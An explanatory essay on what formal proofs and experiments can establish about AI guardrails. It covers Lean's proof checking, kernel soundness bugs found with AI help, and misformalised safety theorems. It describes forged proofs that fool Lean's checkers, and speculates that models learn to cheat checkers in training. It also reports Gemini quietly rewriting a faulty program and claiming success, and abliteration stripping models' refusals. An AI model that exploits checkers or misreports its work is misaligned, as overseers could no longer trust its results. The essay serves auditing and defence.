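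Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, gives a different argument for a limit on verification. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. In 1974 the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that a consistent formal system cannot prove that any particular text has a complexity above a certain level. If it could, a short program could search through all the proofs, find such a text and print it, which would contradict the proof that the text's complexity is high.

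Hasan applies this to records of an AI system's behaviour. He proves that, for large enough *n*, no fixed, sound proof system can establish both that a record *x* complies with a policy and that K(x) is greater than *n*. The result is correct, but it follows from Chaitin's theorem for any policy, because a proof of both statements would include a proof that K(x) is greater than *n*.

He then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant records above a given complexity. This does not follow, because a verifier can prove that a record complies without proving anything about its complexity. Suppose the policy caps each payment at $10,000 and every payment record includes a long memo field. If the memo contains a million random characters, the record is extremely complex, but the verifier only has to read the amount. This example also satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant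 records are plentiful, since the memo can contain anything.

Hasan reasonably recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. But his conclusion would undermine this recommendation, because it implies that in any fixed system some compliant outputs have no proof. His theorem is true of proofs of complexity, but it gives no reason to doubt the payment guardrail.

### The dispute over the physical world

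These limits leave open how far proofs of safety can extend beyond software. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) takes the most ambitious position, and its subtitle calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even a superhuman system cannot do what is mathematically impossible. They also expect AI to find many of the proofs, which people could trust because checking a proof is much easier than discovering one.

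Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, present a wider range of options, with probabilistic guarantees as well as proofs. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in powerful AI. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Relying on tests also means assuming that future conditions will resemble past ones. A self-driving car might complete a million safe miles and then become less safe because human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

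They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the case for better theory, but it is easier to specify that a bridge must not collapse than that an AI system must not harm anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general. They suggest defining harm for a particular setting, or using several specifications together in case one is wrong.

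Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that this will be enough for the most serious threats. A proof concerns symbols, and it applies to the physical world only as far as its model and measurements are accurate. He argues that the systems involved in those threats, such as human biology, are too complex to model accurately enough. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software testing specialist at Anthropic, has also expressed doubts about extending proofs from software to physical systems. Neither objection depends on Rice's theorem, and neither critic denies that formal methods can make software more secure.

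Nora Ammann, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered such objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) by arguing that a useful guarantee does not require a complete and perfect model of the world. A cautious model of a limited setting may be enough, just as the payment guardrail can count a transfer as spent even when it is unclear what the bank did with it.

This reply is convincing where people can state the danger in terms of things a system can observe. Both sides could accept the repaired payment theorem, because it concerns amounts, times and approvals. They would disagree about whether anyone could prove that the agent never makes a payment that harms the company, because that proof would need a model of which invoices are genuine and how managers respond to deception.

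Companies that make DNA to order face the same difficulty. It is easy to specify that a machine must not make any sequence on a list, but much harder to specify that it must not make anything that would cause illness. Microsoft's protein project showed that this difference matters in practice.

The guardrail papers of 2026 prove the easier kind of claim. LeanGuard and ePCA have theorems about tool calls, records and permissions, but neither proves that the agent's actions are harmless. This is evidence about what developers can do now, and it doesn't rule out a useful specification of harm in the future. Anyone who claims to have one should publish the world model along with the proof, so that doctors, fraud investigators or other specialists can look for harmful events that the model omits.

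## Checking a proof written for a computer

Specialists can look for harms that a published specification omits, but few of them will read the proof. Proofs about software are long and repetitive, and human readers miss mistakes in them. Developers therefore often write them in a proof assistant, a program that can check every step. Lean, which Sankar and colleagues used for LeanGuard, is the most popular choice for proofs written by AI. People still have to read the theorem and decide whether to trust the software that checked the proof.

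### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a proof is a piece of data called a term. Every term has a type, and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that, for any propositions *p* and *q*, a proof *h* of "*p* and *q*" yields a proof of "*q* and *p*". In the term after `:=`, `h.2` is the second half of *h*, which proves *q*, and `h.1` is the first half, which proves *p*. The brackets pair them in that order. Lean would reject `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` because a proof of *p* is not a proof of *q*.

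Most people build long terms with tactics instead of writing them by hand. Tactics are short commands, such as "simplify this expression" or "consider each case separately", and each one is a program that builds part of the term. A component called the elaborator runs the tactics, fills in details the author left out, and passes the finished term to the kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that checks whether a proof is valid. A faulty tactic or a language model's mistake may produce a bad term, but the kernel should reject it.

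A reader can skip a proof that the kernel has checked. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that in August 2026 the company's Claude models wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. A sceptic needs to read only that line and the definitions it uses, because the kernel checks the rest.

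The sceptic must also accept the trusted base, which is everything a proof depends on but does not itself verify. Lean's trusted base includes its logic, the kernel's code and the computer that runs it. The logic is probably the safest part. *Lean4Lean*, a paper on building a verified proof checker, cites an earlier proof that Lean's logic is consistent, provided that standard set theory is consistent when extended with certain very large infinite sets. The kernel's code is more likely to contain a fault. qedra has more code in its trusted base, because its users must trust all of z3, a much bigger program than Lean's kernel.

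### The four checks in Lean's manual

*Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of The Lean Language Reference, recommends four checks of increasing strength. How many a reader needs depends on who wrote the proof. An honest author may make mistakes, but a malicious one may exploit bugs or disguise what the theorem means. The manual treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. This is sensible even if the AI system intends no harm, because a system trained to get proofs accepted may find ways to get false ones accepted.

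The weakest check is to build the project and see no errors or warnings. In an editor, two blue ticks next to the theorem give the same assurance. Either check catches steps that do not work and most faults in tactics. It also catches `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing part of a proof, if it is in the theorem's own proof.

Some claims fail even this check. *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof* (Sweeney, 2025) asked Lean's user forum about a short proof of the conjecture that someone had posted online, and the code produced 32 errors. In another case, a computer scientist believed he had solved a major mathematical problem because Lean accepted most of his proof and underlined only a few places in red. He made bets on it but had not produced a finished proof by their deadline. A few remaining errors often mean that an ordinary program is nearly done, but in a proof, one of them may mark a false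 step, which the author can't repair by changing the theorem.

A proof can build cleanly even if it relies on incomplete theorems. An author could leave `sorry` in the proof of an imported theorem, use that theorem in the main proof, and still get blue ticks.

**List the axioms.** An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, including those used by other theorems in its proof. Most proofs use some or all of three standard axioms:

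- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets a proof group related objects and treat them as equal, as people do with ½ and 2/4.
- `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick a member of any collection known not to be empty, without saying which.

All three are harmless to soundness, but a proof that uses `Classical.choice` may establish that a safe plan exists without providing a way to compute one. If the list includes `sorryAx`, the proof has a gap somewhere. Any other name means that the author assumed something extra, which could be the claim at issue.

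Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why this check matters. Its fake proof got blue ticks in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The proof relied on native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the answer instead of having the kernel work it out. For a one-byte slice of a text at an extremely distant position, the compiled code returned the whole text, while Lean's logical definition returned an empty one. Together, these results prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved.

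Listing the axioms exposed the trick, because a fourth appeared beside the standard three. The manual names `Lean.trustCompiler` as the warning sign, but the extra axiom in this fake proof had a longer name ending in `native_decide.ax_1_1`. Readers should therefore be suspicious of any axiom beyond the standard three, whatever its name. Some well-tested tactics use native evaluation legitimately, but relying on them means trusting the compiler too, and the two stronger checks can't handle proofs that use native evaluation.

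**lean4checker rechecks a proof after the build.** Lean lets libraries run their own code during a build. Mathematicians use this feature, called metaprogramming, to add notation and write new tactics, but a dishonest author can use it to insert a theorem into Lean's records without sending the proof to the kernel. Lean stores the results of a build in files, and lean4checker reads those files and passes each proof through the kernel again, which catches the inserted theorem. The `--fresh` option makes it recheck the imported files too.

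lean4checker assumes that the stored files are well formed, so an attacker can craft a damaged file to mislead it. It also runs after the build, when the author's code has already had the chance to tamper with the computer. And it checks whatever statement Lean recorded, although a hostile library can change how Lean reads the text of a theorem. A reader might see "every deletion has approval" on the screen while Lean has recorded and proved something else.

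**Compare the theorem with a trusted statement.** The strongest check uses a program documented in Lean's *Comparator*. The reader writes the theorem in a file called the challenge, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The author supplies a second file, the solution, which contains the same theorem with a real proof. Comparator then works as follows:

1. It builds each file in a sandbox.
2. It exports the results as plain data, so that none of the author's code has to run again.
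3. It compares every definition used in the two statements and rejects the solution if any of them differs.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms the reader has allowed.
5. It passes the whole solution through Lean's kernel.

Comparator catches everything the weaker checks catch, as well as disguised statements and hostile builds. It can still accept a false theorem if the kernel has a bug or the code escapes the sandbox. To reduce the first risk, the reader can turn on a second kernel, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. The manual describes independent kernels as a future feature, but Comparator now supports nanoda, although the sample configuration leaves it off.

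Comparator's guarantee also depends on the reader not having already built the untrusted proof on the same machine, since a hostile build could have altered the challenge file. The manual presents the checks from weakest to strongest, but a reader who distrusts the author should run Comparator first, on a machine that has never built the proof.

### Misformalisation

Comparator cannot tell whether the challenge file says what the reader meant. Misformalisation is a formal statement that does not say what its author or reader takes it to say. It can happen in a few lines. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a filter never leaks private data and needs to exclude empty messages. The theorem should assume that the message's length is greater than zero, but the developer types the wrong sign:

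```lean
theorem no_leak (message : String) (h : message.length < 0) :
    leaks message = false :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero message.length)
```

No message has a length below zero, so the assumption can never hold. The theorem therefore applies to no messages, and it is true even of a filter that leaks everything. Its proof contains nothing about how the filter works, which is a useful warning sign in a short proof but easy to miss in a long one.

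A definition can also make a theorem trivial. In this example, the developer wrote a temporary definition of "harmful" and forgot to replace it:

```lean
def harmful (command : String) : Bool := false

theorem never_harmful (command : String) : harmful command = false := rfl
```

The proof, `rfl`, means that both sides are equal by definition. Someone who read only the theorem would think the developer had proved that every command is harmless.

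Other properties are meaningful but weaker than their names:

```lean
def KeepsSecret (reply password : String) : Prop := reply ≠ password
```

This definition requires only that the reply differ from the password. If the password is "hunter2", the reply "The password is hunter2" satisfies it. The original payment theorem had a similar weakness, because it capped single transfers but not their total.

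Comparator's documentation includes an example of how an author can exploit a definition. The author must determine whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, is true by filling in a blank definition of the answer and proving that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. The answer is supposed to be "true" or "false", but the author can instead define it as the Riemann hypothesis itself. The equivalence is then trivial to prove, and Comparator accepts the proof. Lean's developers therefore require an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever the author fills in a definition.

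The formal statement may also describe the wrong program. Two specialists gave an early version of Google's Gemini a sorting program with a deliberate fault and asked it to write a test. Gemini rewrote the program without the fault, tested its own version and reported success. A model that translates a program into Lean could do the same, and then prove a theorem about its own version rather than the program people run. It could also assume that the original program always finishes, which might be what the user wanted to check.

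A few small theorems can expose many of these mistakes. If the developer tries to give a message that satisfies the assumption in `no_leak`, they will find that none exists. If they try to prove that a command known to erase a disk counts as `harmful`, Lean will reject the proof. They can also try to prove that the reply containing "hunter2" violates `KeepsSecret`. ss1738's experiment of deleting qedra's rebase rule is a similar check, because it shows that the specification can fail.

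It also helps if the system that proves a theorem did not write its statement. Some Lean users write the main statement with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in it are at least not adversarial. In the Fermat project, Claude agents usually checked one another's intermediate statements before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones early. For the final theorem, Anthropic used Comparator to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community library of mathematics. A developer who proves that a guardrail blocks "harmful" commands will rarely have an established definition of "harmful" to compare with.

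### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A correct statement and a clean result from Comparator are not conclusive if the kernel has a soundness bug, a fault that lets a proof checker accept a false statement. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar demonstrated this with the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians had tried for decades to settle. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

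On 25 July, Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. It contained no `sorry`, listed no suspicious axioms, and passed both the kernel and a version of nanoda. Kumar had a commercial reason to embarrass Lean, but the bug was real. He was using it to publicise his new company, which uses Candle, a proof checker that he helped to build and whose own correctness has a computer-checked proof.

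On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan traced the disproof to the bug and reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true. Anyone with a proof of `False` can derive any other statement, including "this guardrail blocks every attack". Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, according to Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, whom skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They released it the same day (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026).

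The bug was in how the kernel handled some complicated type definitions. The kernel built and checked a simplified version of each one, but never checked the parts of the original that the simplified version left out. Kumar's proof contained a malformed expression in one of those parts. The elaborator would have rejected that expression in ordinary Lean source code, but a metaprogram can send a definition straight to the kernel.

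nanoda did not have this bug. It did inspect the hidden expression, but the version that accepted the disproof had a separate bug and failed to check a name inside the expression. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and it had a fix a week before Gopinathan reported Lean's. The disproof was therefore built to pass through two unrelated holes, one of which a user could have closed by updating nanoda. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that both bugs surfaced together because models had become good enough to find them.

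Brossard (2026) wrote in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, a security advisory published on 2 August, that no stable release yet contained the fix, but Lean's release notes date the fixed version, 4.32.2, to 28 July. He also treated nanoda's acceptance as evidence that an independent checker could not protect against this flaw. The release notes contradict this, which matters to anyone deciding whether to run a second kernel. Like the release notes, VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists 4.32.2 as unaffected.

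Brossard built a proof that 0 = 1 and ran it with Lean's strictest kernel setting. The axiom list was empty, and replaying the proof through the kernel also succeeded. According to the release notes, the bug could get past Comparator too, so all four of the manual's checks could have passed a false theorem. However, people who read Kumar's disproof could see that it was a cheat, as could Claude when someone asked it to review the code. Reading a proof is therefore still worthwhile when it is short enough.

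### More soundness bugs, many found with AI

Kumar's bug was one of several. Six days earlier, Lean's developers had fixed another, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), that bug could not make Comparator accept a false proof, because exploiting it required running an attacker's code in the same process as the kernel. A larger set of repairs followed on 10 August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) identifies one bug besides the Collatz bug that affected Comparator, unless the user also ran a checker such as nanoda.

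Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove `False`. The fixes came out on 21 August in *Lean 4.33.1* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026). *Lean 4.34.0* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), dated 14 September, adds several checks in case similar bugs remain. Selsam's reports and the Collatz case give some idea of how much a second kernel helps.

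| Fault in Lean | Effect on nanoda |
|---|---|
| The kernel skipped part of a definition (the Collatz bug) | An outdated version accepted the false proof because of a separate bug |
| Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | Rejected both of the false proofs that an OpenAI agent built |
| The kernel did not reject certain malformed expressions when deciding whether they were propositions | Accepted the false proof |
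| A memory counter could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes free | Not affected |

An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have stopped three of the four. This is good evidence for running it, though four cases are too few to give a reliable rate. Independent programmers can still make the same mistake, as they did in the fourth case. This may happen more easily with Lean because its logic is fully specified only by what the kernel accepts, so anyone who writes another kernel must partly copy the official one. A third checker, lean4lean, probably did not have the bug that nanoda shared, but it did have the Collatz bug because its developers had copied the official kernel's treatment of those definitions.

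Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. In March 2026, researchers using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven in Rocq, formerly called Coq, which is older than Lean. By one count, Agda's public list of bugs that allow proofs of falsehood had 9 open and 74 closed. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a response to the Collatz case, Lawrence Paulson notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle, which he originally developed.

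Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history. *Lean4Lean* attributes the later bugs to features the developers added for speed, including the treatment of definitions that Kumar exploited. A smaller kernel is easier to get right, but it may be too slow for proofs the size of Anthropic's.

The bugs that Selsam reported need deliberately constructed input and do not arise from ordinary source code. They give almost no reason to doubt a proof that a careful mathematician wrote by hand, but they matter for proofs from strangers and AI systems. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" and that this will keep happening.

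### A bet on whether experts would notice

After the Collatz case, a security specialist and a Lean programmer bet $256 on whether an AI-written proof would soon fool experts for longer. The security specialist wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-written Lean proof that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it, and it takes at least 48 hours to discover that the proof is flawed. The flaw can be a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean. The loser will give the money to a charity the winner chooses.

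Both expect more soundness bugs to appear and AI systems to cheat. The security specialist argues that companies have a strong financial incentive to train models on proofs, because a computer can check them. This training, called reinforcement learning, rewards whatever the checker accepts, and models trained this way have repeatedly learned to cheat. OpenAI may have discovered some of the bugs it reported when a model exploited them during training, although nobody outside the company seems to know. The specialist also points out that security experts often overlook attacks that break their basic assumptions. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, repeatedly reading one part of a memory chip changes data in another part.

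The Lean programmer thinks experts would find the flaw quickly, because the features that let an attacker manipulate Lean also let defenders inspect a proof in many ways. A trick that gets past the kernel is likely to fail another check. For instance, if someone writes Kumar's malformed definition as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before it reaches the kernel. Code that tampers with Lean also has to call distinctive functions, which a text search can often find. Comparator exports a proof as inert data, so experts can examine it without running the attacker's code.

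Kumar's disproof would probably not have won the security specialist the bet, because reviewers could tell that it was cheating, even though it could pass Comparator and Gopinathan traced the bug only three days later. A proof millions of lines long would be much harder to review, and the Lean programmer accepts that size is a serious worry. The programmer also admits paying little attention to misformalisation. That is a significant gap for safety claims, because an error in a new definition of "harmful" requires no distinctive functions and looks the same however Lean displays it.

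### When proofs are cheap

For most of Lean's history, writing a proof took enough work to deter frivolous claims. This is no longer so, because language models can produce many proofs without human help. In a 2025 benchmark for vericoding, which means having a language model write a program together with a computer-checked proof that it meets a given specification, the success rates were 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a language that relies heavily on automatic provers to fill in steps. The tasks differed between languages, so these rates do not establish that Lean is three times as hard as Dafny.

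The Fermat proof, a year later, was far more ambitious, taking dozens of Claude agents and about six billion tokens (the units of text a language model produces), which is beyond most people's budgets. But Anthropic also reports that researchers with three consumer subscriptions took three days to formalise another substantial result, Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. A September post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) compares Lean with Python and concludes that people no longer need to write either, since AI can generate the code. These projects are in pure mathematics and don't update the vericoding rates. Mathematicians had also already worked out the arguments, whereas a developer with a new guardrail has to find the proof as well as formalise it.

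If the checker is sound, a low success rate does not make an accepted proof less reliable. If a model fails nine times and succeeds once, the kernel rejects the nine failures and the developer publishes the success. But repeated attempts are more dangerous if the checker has a flaw, because each one is another chance to find it. Someone who keeps searching until the checker accepts a proof may unintentionally produce a false one. This is a good reason to check the final proof with a kernel that was not used in the search.

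A formal proof used to be evidence that its author had worked on the problem for months and probably understood the theorem. Now the author may understand neither the proof nor the statement. A reader should therefore give little weight to a proof's length and spend the time on its definitions instead. Anthropic set a good example with its Fermat proof by checking it with Comparator and nanoda, reporting the axioms and publishing the code. It ran the checks in August, possibly before the Lean release of August 21. Nothing suggests that the proof relies on any of the bugs fixed in that release, but anyone can run it through a newer kernel to make sure.

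### A checklist for readers

If the author is a person with a good reputation and no reason to cheat, it is usually enough to build the project, list the axioms and run lean4checker. For a proof from a stranger, or one that an AI system wrote and nobody reviewed, a reader should do the following:

1. Write the theorem's statement independently of the proof's author, in a file that imports only trusted libraries.
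2. Read every definition that the statement uses, including definitions that those definitions use, until only standard library terms remain.
3. Give an example that satisfies all the assumptions. Then prove that some known harmful cases violate the property.
4. Set up a machine that has never built or opened the proof, and do not run the check from an administrator's account.
5. Install the current versions of Lean, Comparator and nanoda, and look for kernel fixes in the latest release notes.
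6. Run Comparator with nanoda turned on, and allow only the three standard axioms.
7. If the proof needs native evaluation, ask the author for a version that doesn't. If there is none, describe the result as depending on Lean's compiler.
8. Search the source for metaprograms that send definitions directly to the kernel or change how Lean reads a theorem. Ask the author to explain any that turn up.
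9. Record the versions used, keep the proof, and check it again whenever Lean's developers fix a soundness bug.
10. Find out whether the theorem is about the program that users run or about a model of it, because faults outside the proved code need ordinary testing.

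## Repeating the experiments and testing the running system

A guardrail with a valid proof can still fail when someone runs it. The proof is about a formal model, which may not match the code. There can also be faults in the compiler, which turns the code into machine instructions, or in the runtime, the support code that allocates memory and reads files. Users can also send inputs the model doesn't cover. Ordinary testing finds many of these problems. Outsiders also use it to check the many safety claims that rest on experiments alone.

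### Faults outside the proved code

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for faults in three research prototypes whose developers had proved them correct. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers and uses a protocol to keep the copies consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs, but more than eight months of searching turned up none in the proved protocols.

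Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. One server assumed that a single read from the network would return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part had arrived. It also let a client insert an extra command by putting a line break in the name of a piece of data. Three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of those could make a tool accept an incorrect program. The other two bugs were in specifications.

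The faulty components typically had only a few hundred lines of code, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built a toolkit that tests only the unproved parts, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed it after finding the bugs, so it would probably detect a smaller share of the bugs in a new system.

In a similar case from 2026, AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, in Lean and proved it correct. Lean's creator presented it in a talk with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input" (de Moura (2026), in *Lean*). One of its main theorems establishes that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. On its own, this theorem does not cover larger inputs or compressed files from elsewhere, the kind an attacker would send.

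kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when a blogger had Claude attack the library over a weekend. He first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up on learning that the code was verified. Claude mainly used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In about 105 million runs it found no memory faults in the library's own Lean code, but it found two faults elsewhere.

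One fault was in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes, and it keeps that sum in a 64-bit number, which cannot exceed 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file's stated size is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and allows the program to read far more than that into them. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the fault, which affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. It differs from a soundness bug because the theorem about compression remains true even though the program malfunctions.

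The other fault was in the code that reads ZIP archives, about which no theorems had been proved. This code uses the size stated in the file for its contents without checking it. If the stated size is several exabytes, the program runs out of memory and crashes. The ordinary unzip program compares the stated size with the real size of the file. The lack of this check also let the malicious ZIP file reach the runtime, so a few lines of code would have protected lean-zip from both faults.

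Formal verification can still miss vulnerabilities. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) reports thirteen in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. According to *The Verification Facade* (2026), a post by Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, a longer list of sixteen also included wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms. Kobeissi is a harsh critic of Cryspen, the company that develops libcrux, but Cryspen makes part of the same argument. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* warns users of an older verified library that they must still trust the compilers, the system libraries and any unverified code.

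### Translating a program into a model

Sankar and colleagues wrote LeanGuard's rules in Lean, so they had nothing to translate. Most software is written in other languages. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes how to verify cryptographic code written in Rust, a language popular for security-critical programs. A tool translates the Rust into Lean, and engineers write a specification for the result. Engineers and AI provers then write the proofs, and Lean's kernel checks them.

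One of their two translation tools is Aeneas. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) explains that it turns Rust programs into pure functions, which take and return values without referring to memory. A Rust function that changes a variable in place becomes a Lean function that takes the old value and returns the new one. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) explains that this is sound because Rust's ownership rules prevent anything else from accessing the variable in the meantime. Loops become functions that call themselves. Every arithmetic operation returns either a result or an explicit failure, so a proof has to account for numbers that grow too large.

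An invented example shows what can still go wrong. A guardrail counts unapproved payments in an 8-bit number, which can hold values up to 255. The Rust function that adds one to the count becomes, in Lean,

record(*c*) = ok(*c* + 1) if *c* < 255, and fail if *c* = 255.

The developer proves that whenever the Lean function `record` returns a count, the count is correct. But in a Rust program compiled for release with the default settings, a number that grows too large wraps around to 0 instead of stopping the program. The guardrail's count therefore returns to 0 at the 256th payment. The developer should either prove that `record` never fails or compile the program with overflow checks turned on.

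Klaus and colleagues call the kernel's check the trust boundary of their method. This overstates what the check covers, because the kernel can't verify that the Lean code matches the Rust. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) criticizes their other translation tool, Cryspen's Hax, on this point. It identifies three kinds of gap between Rust programs and Hax's translations, including steps that distort the program's meaning. Kobeissi studied Hax's output in F\*, another language for proofs, so the findings may not apply to its newer Lean output. Klaus and colleagues cite the criticism and say they kept to simple functions, which Hax translates reliably.

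The tools also cannot translate all Rust code. Aeneas could not handle a general-purpose function called `fold_matrix`, so the engineers wrote a simpler version, `fold_step`, and proved that one correct. They state that the two are equivalent but do not prove it. Anyone who relies on the result should run both functions on the same large set of inputs and compare the outputs.

Comparing a project's summary with its theorems can also reveal discrepancies. For another function, a table in the same paper lists six theorems under "What was proved", but according to the text, four of them still contain `sorry`. Klaus and colleagues describe one of the two finished theorems as limiting the function's result in general, but the Lean statement covers only the case in which one of the inputs is absent. Because they published their code, readers can find such discrepancies by listing the axioms and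 reading the theorem statements.

### A procedure for experimental claims

Most published safety mechanisms come with experiments but no proof. Suppose the maker of a fraud filter claims that it blocks 95% of fraudulent messages. A tester could check this claim as follows.

1. **Fix the claim and the failure criterion.** Before running anything, write down the filter's version, the kind of messages, what counts as a failure and which result would refute the claim. Decide how to count crashes and unclear cases, and when to stop. A tester who can stop whenever the numbers look good will usually get good numbers.

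2. **Reproduce the result with the authors' code and data.** If the number does not return, ask the authors why before drawing conclusions, because the cause may be a different version of a software library. Repeat the run with several random seeds and report the worst result as well as the average. The re-examination of TAR found its most important results this way.

3. **Replicate it on other models and data.** Change one thing at a time. If the tester replaces the model and the messages together and the score falls to 70%, nobody will know which change was responsible.

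4. **Check the judge.** Researchers often use a language model to decide whether each output is harmful. Have people label a sample of the same outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which outputs came from the protected system. The sample should include outputs that the judge passed, since people who review only the reported failures will never find the ones it missed.

5. **Give the mechanism to someone who knows how it works.** Record how much time, money and access this person had. The attack should first succeed against an unprotected system, because an attack that never works is no test of the protection.

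6. **Measure refusals of harmless requests.** A filter that blocks everything stops 100% of fraud. The sample should include ordinary messages and harmless ones that resemble fraud, such as a bank employee asking how to recognise a phishing email.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the filter blocks all 300 fraudulent messages that the tester tries. The share of such messages that the filter misses is then at most about 1%, at 95% confidence, by the 3/*n* rule for tests with no failures.

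A service that handles a million such messages a day could still miss 10,000 of them without contradicting the test. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials cannot show that. To bring the upper limit down to one miss a day, the tester would need about three million trials with no misses. A single miss in the 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The trials must also be independent. If the tester writes 30 messages and rephrases each ten times, a filter that detects one version will probably detect the other nine. In the worst case, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is 9.5%. The same problem arises when a tester asks a model the same question repeatedly, so the margin of error should depend on the number of different questions as well as the number of answers.

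Even with independent trials, the 1% limit applies only to messages drawn at random from the same source as the test messages, not to messages chosen by an opponent. Suppose one message in 10,000 gets past the filter. A random test of 300 messages would find no fault 97% of the time. But a fraudster who discovers a message that gets through can send it a thousand times, and the filter will miss it every time.

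The fault in Lean's runtime is an extreme case. By the formula above, the sum wraps around for only 24 of the 2⁶⁴ possible sizes. A tester choosing sizes at random would hit one about once in 10¹⁸ attempts, but an attacker who has read the code can put one in a file on the first try. For the same reason, lean-zip's 105 million runs do not show that its failure rate under attack is at most 3 in 105 million. They are good evidence mainly because the fuzzing software looked for unusual inputs and Claude added 48 files modelled on known attacks.

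The same arithmetic applies to harmless requests. If the filter blocks none of 300 ordinary messages, it could still wrongly block up to 1% of such messages. Testers usually have plenty of harmless messages, so they have little reason to stop at 300.

### Rules registered before the results

To show that they fixed their criteria in advance, researchers can register them, which means recording them with a date before taking the measurements. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft registered the criteria for his August 2026 study of Fool's Gold, a new safeguard for open-weight models.

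*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) trains a model to answer dangerous requests with convincing but faulty instructions once an attacker has removed its refusals. It does not try to prevent the removal. The attack it addresses, called abliteration, edits the weights to remove the internal signal that leads to refusals, and takes minutes on a home computer. During training, Russinovich simulates this attack and rewards faulty answers only while the simulation is on. Separate training terms keep the unattacked model's behaviour close to the original.

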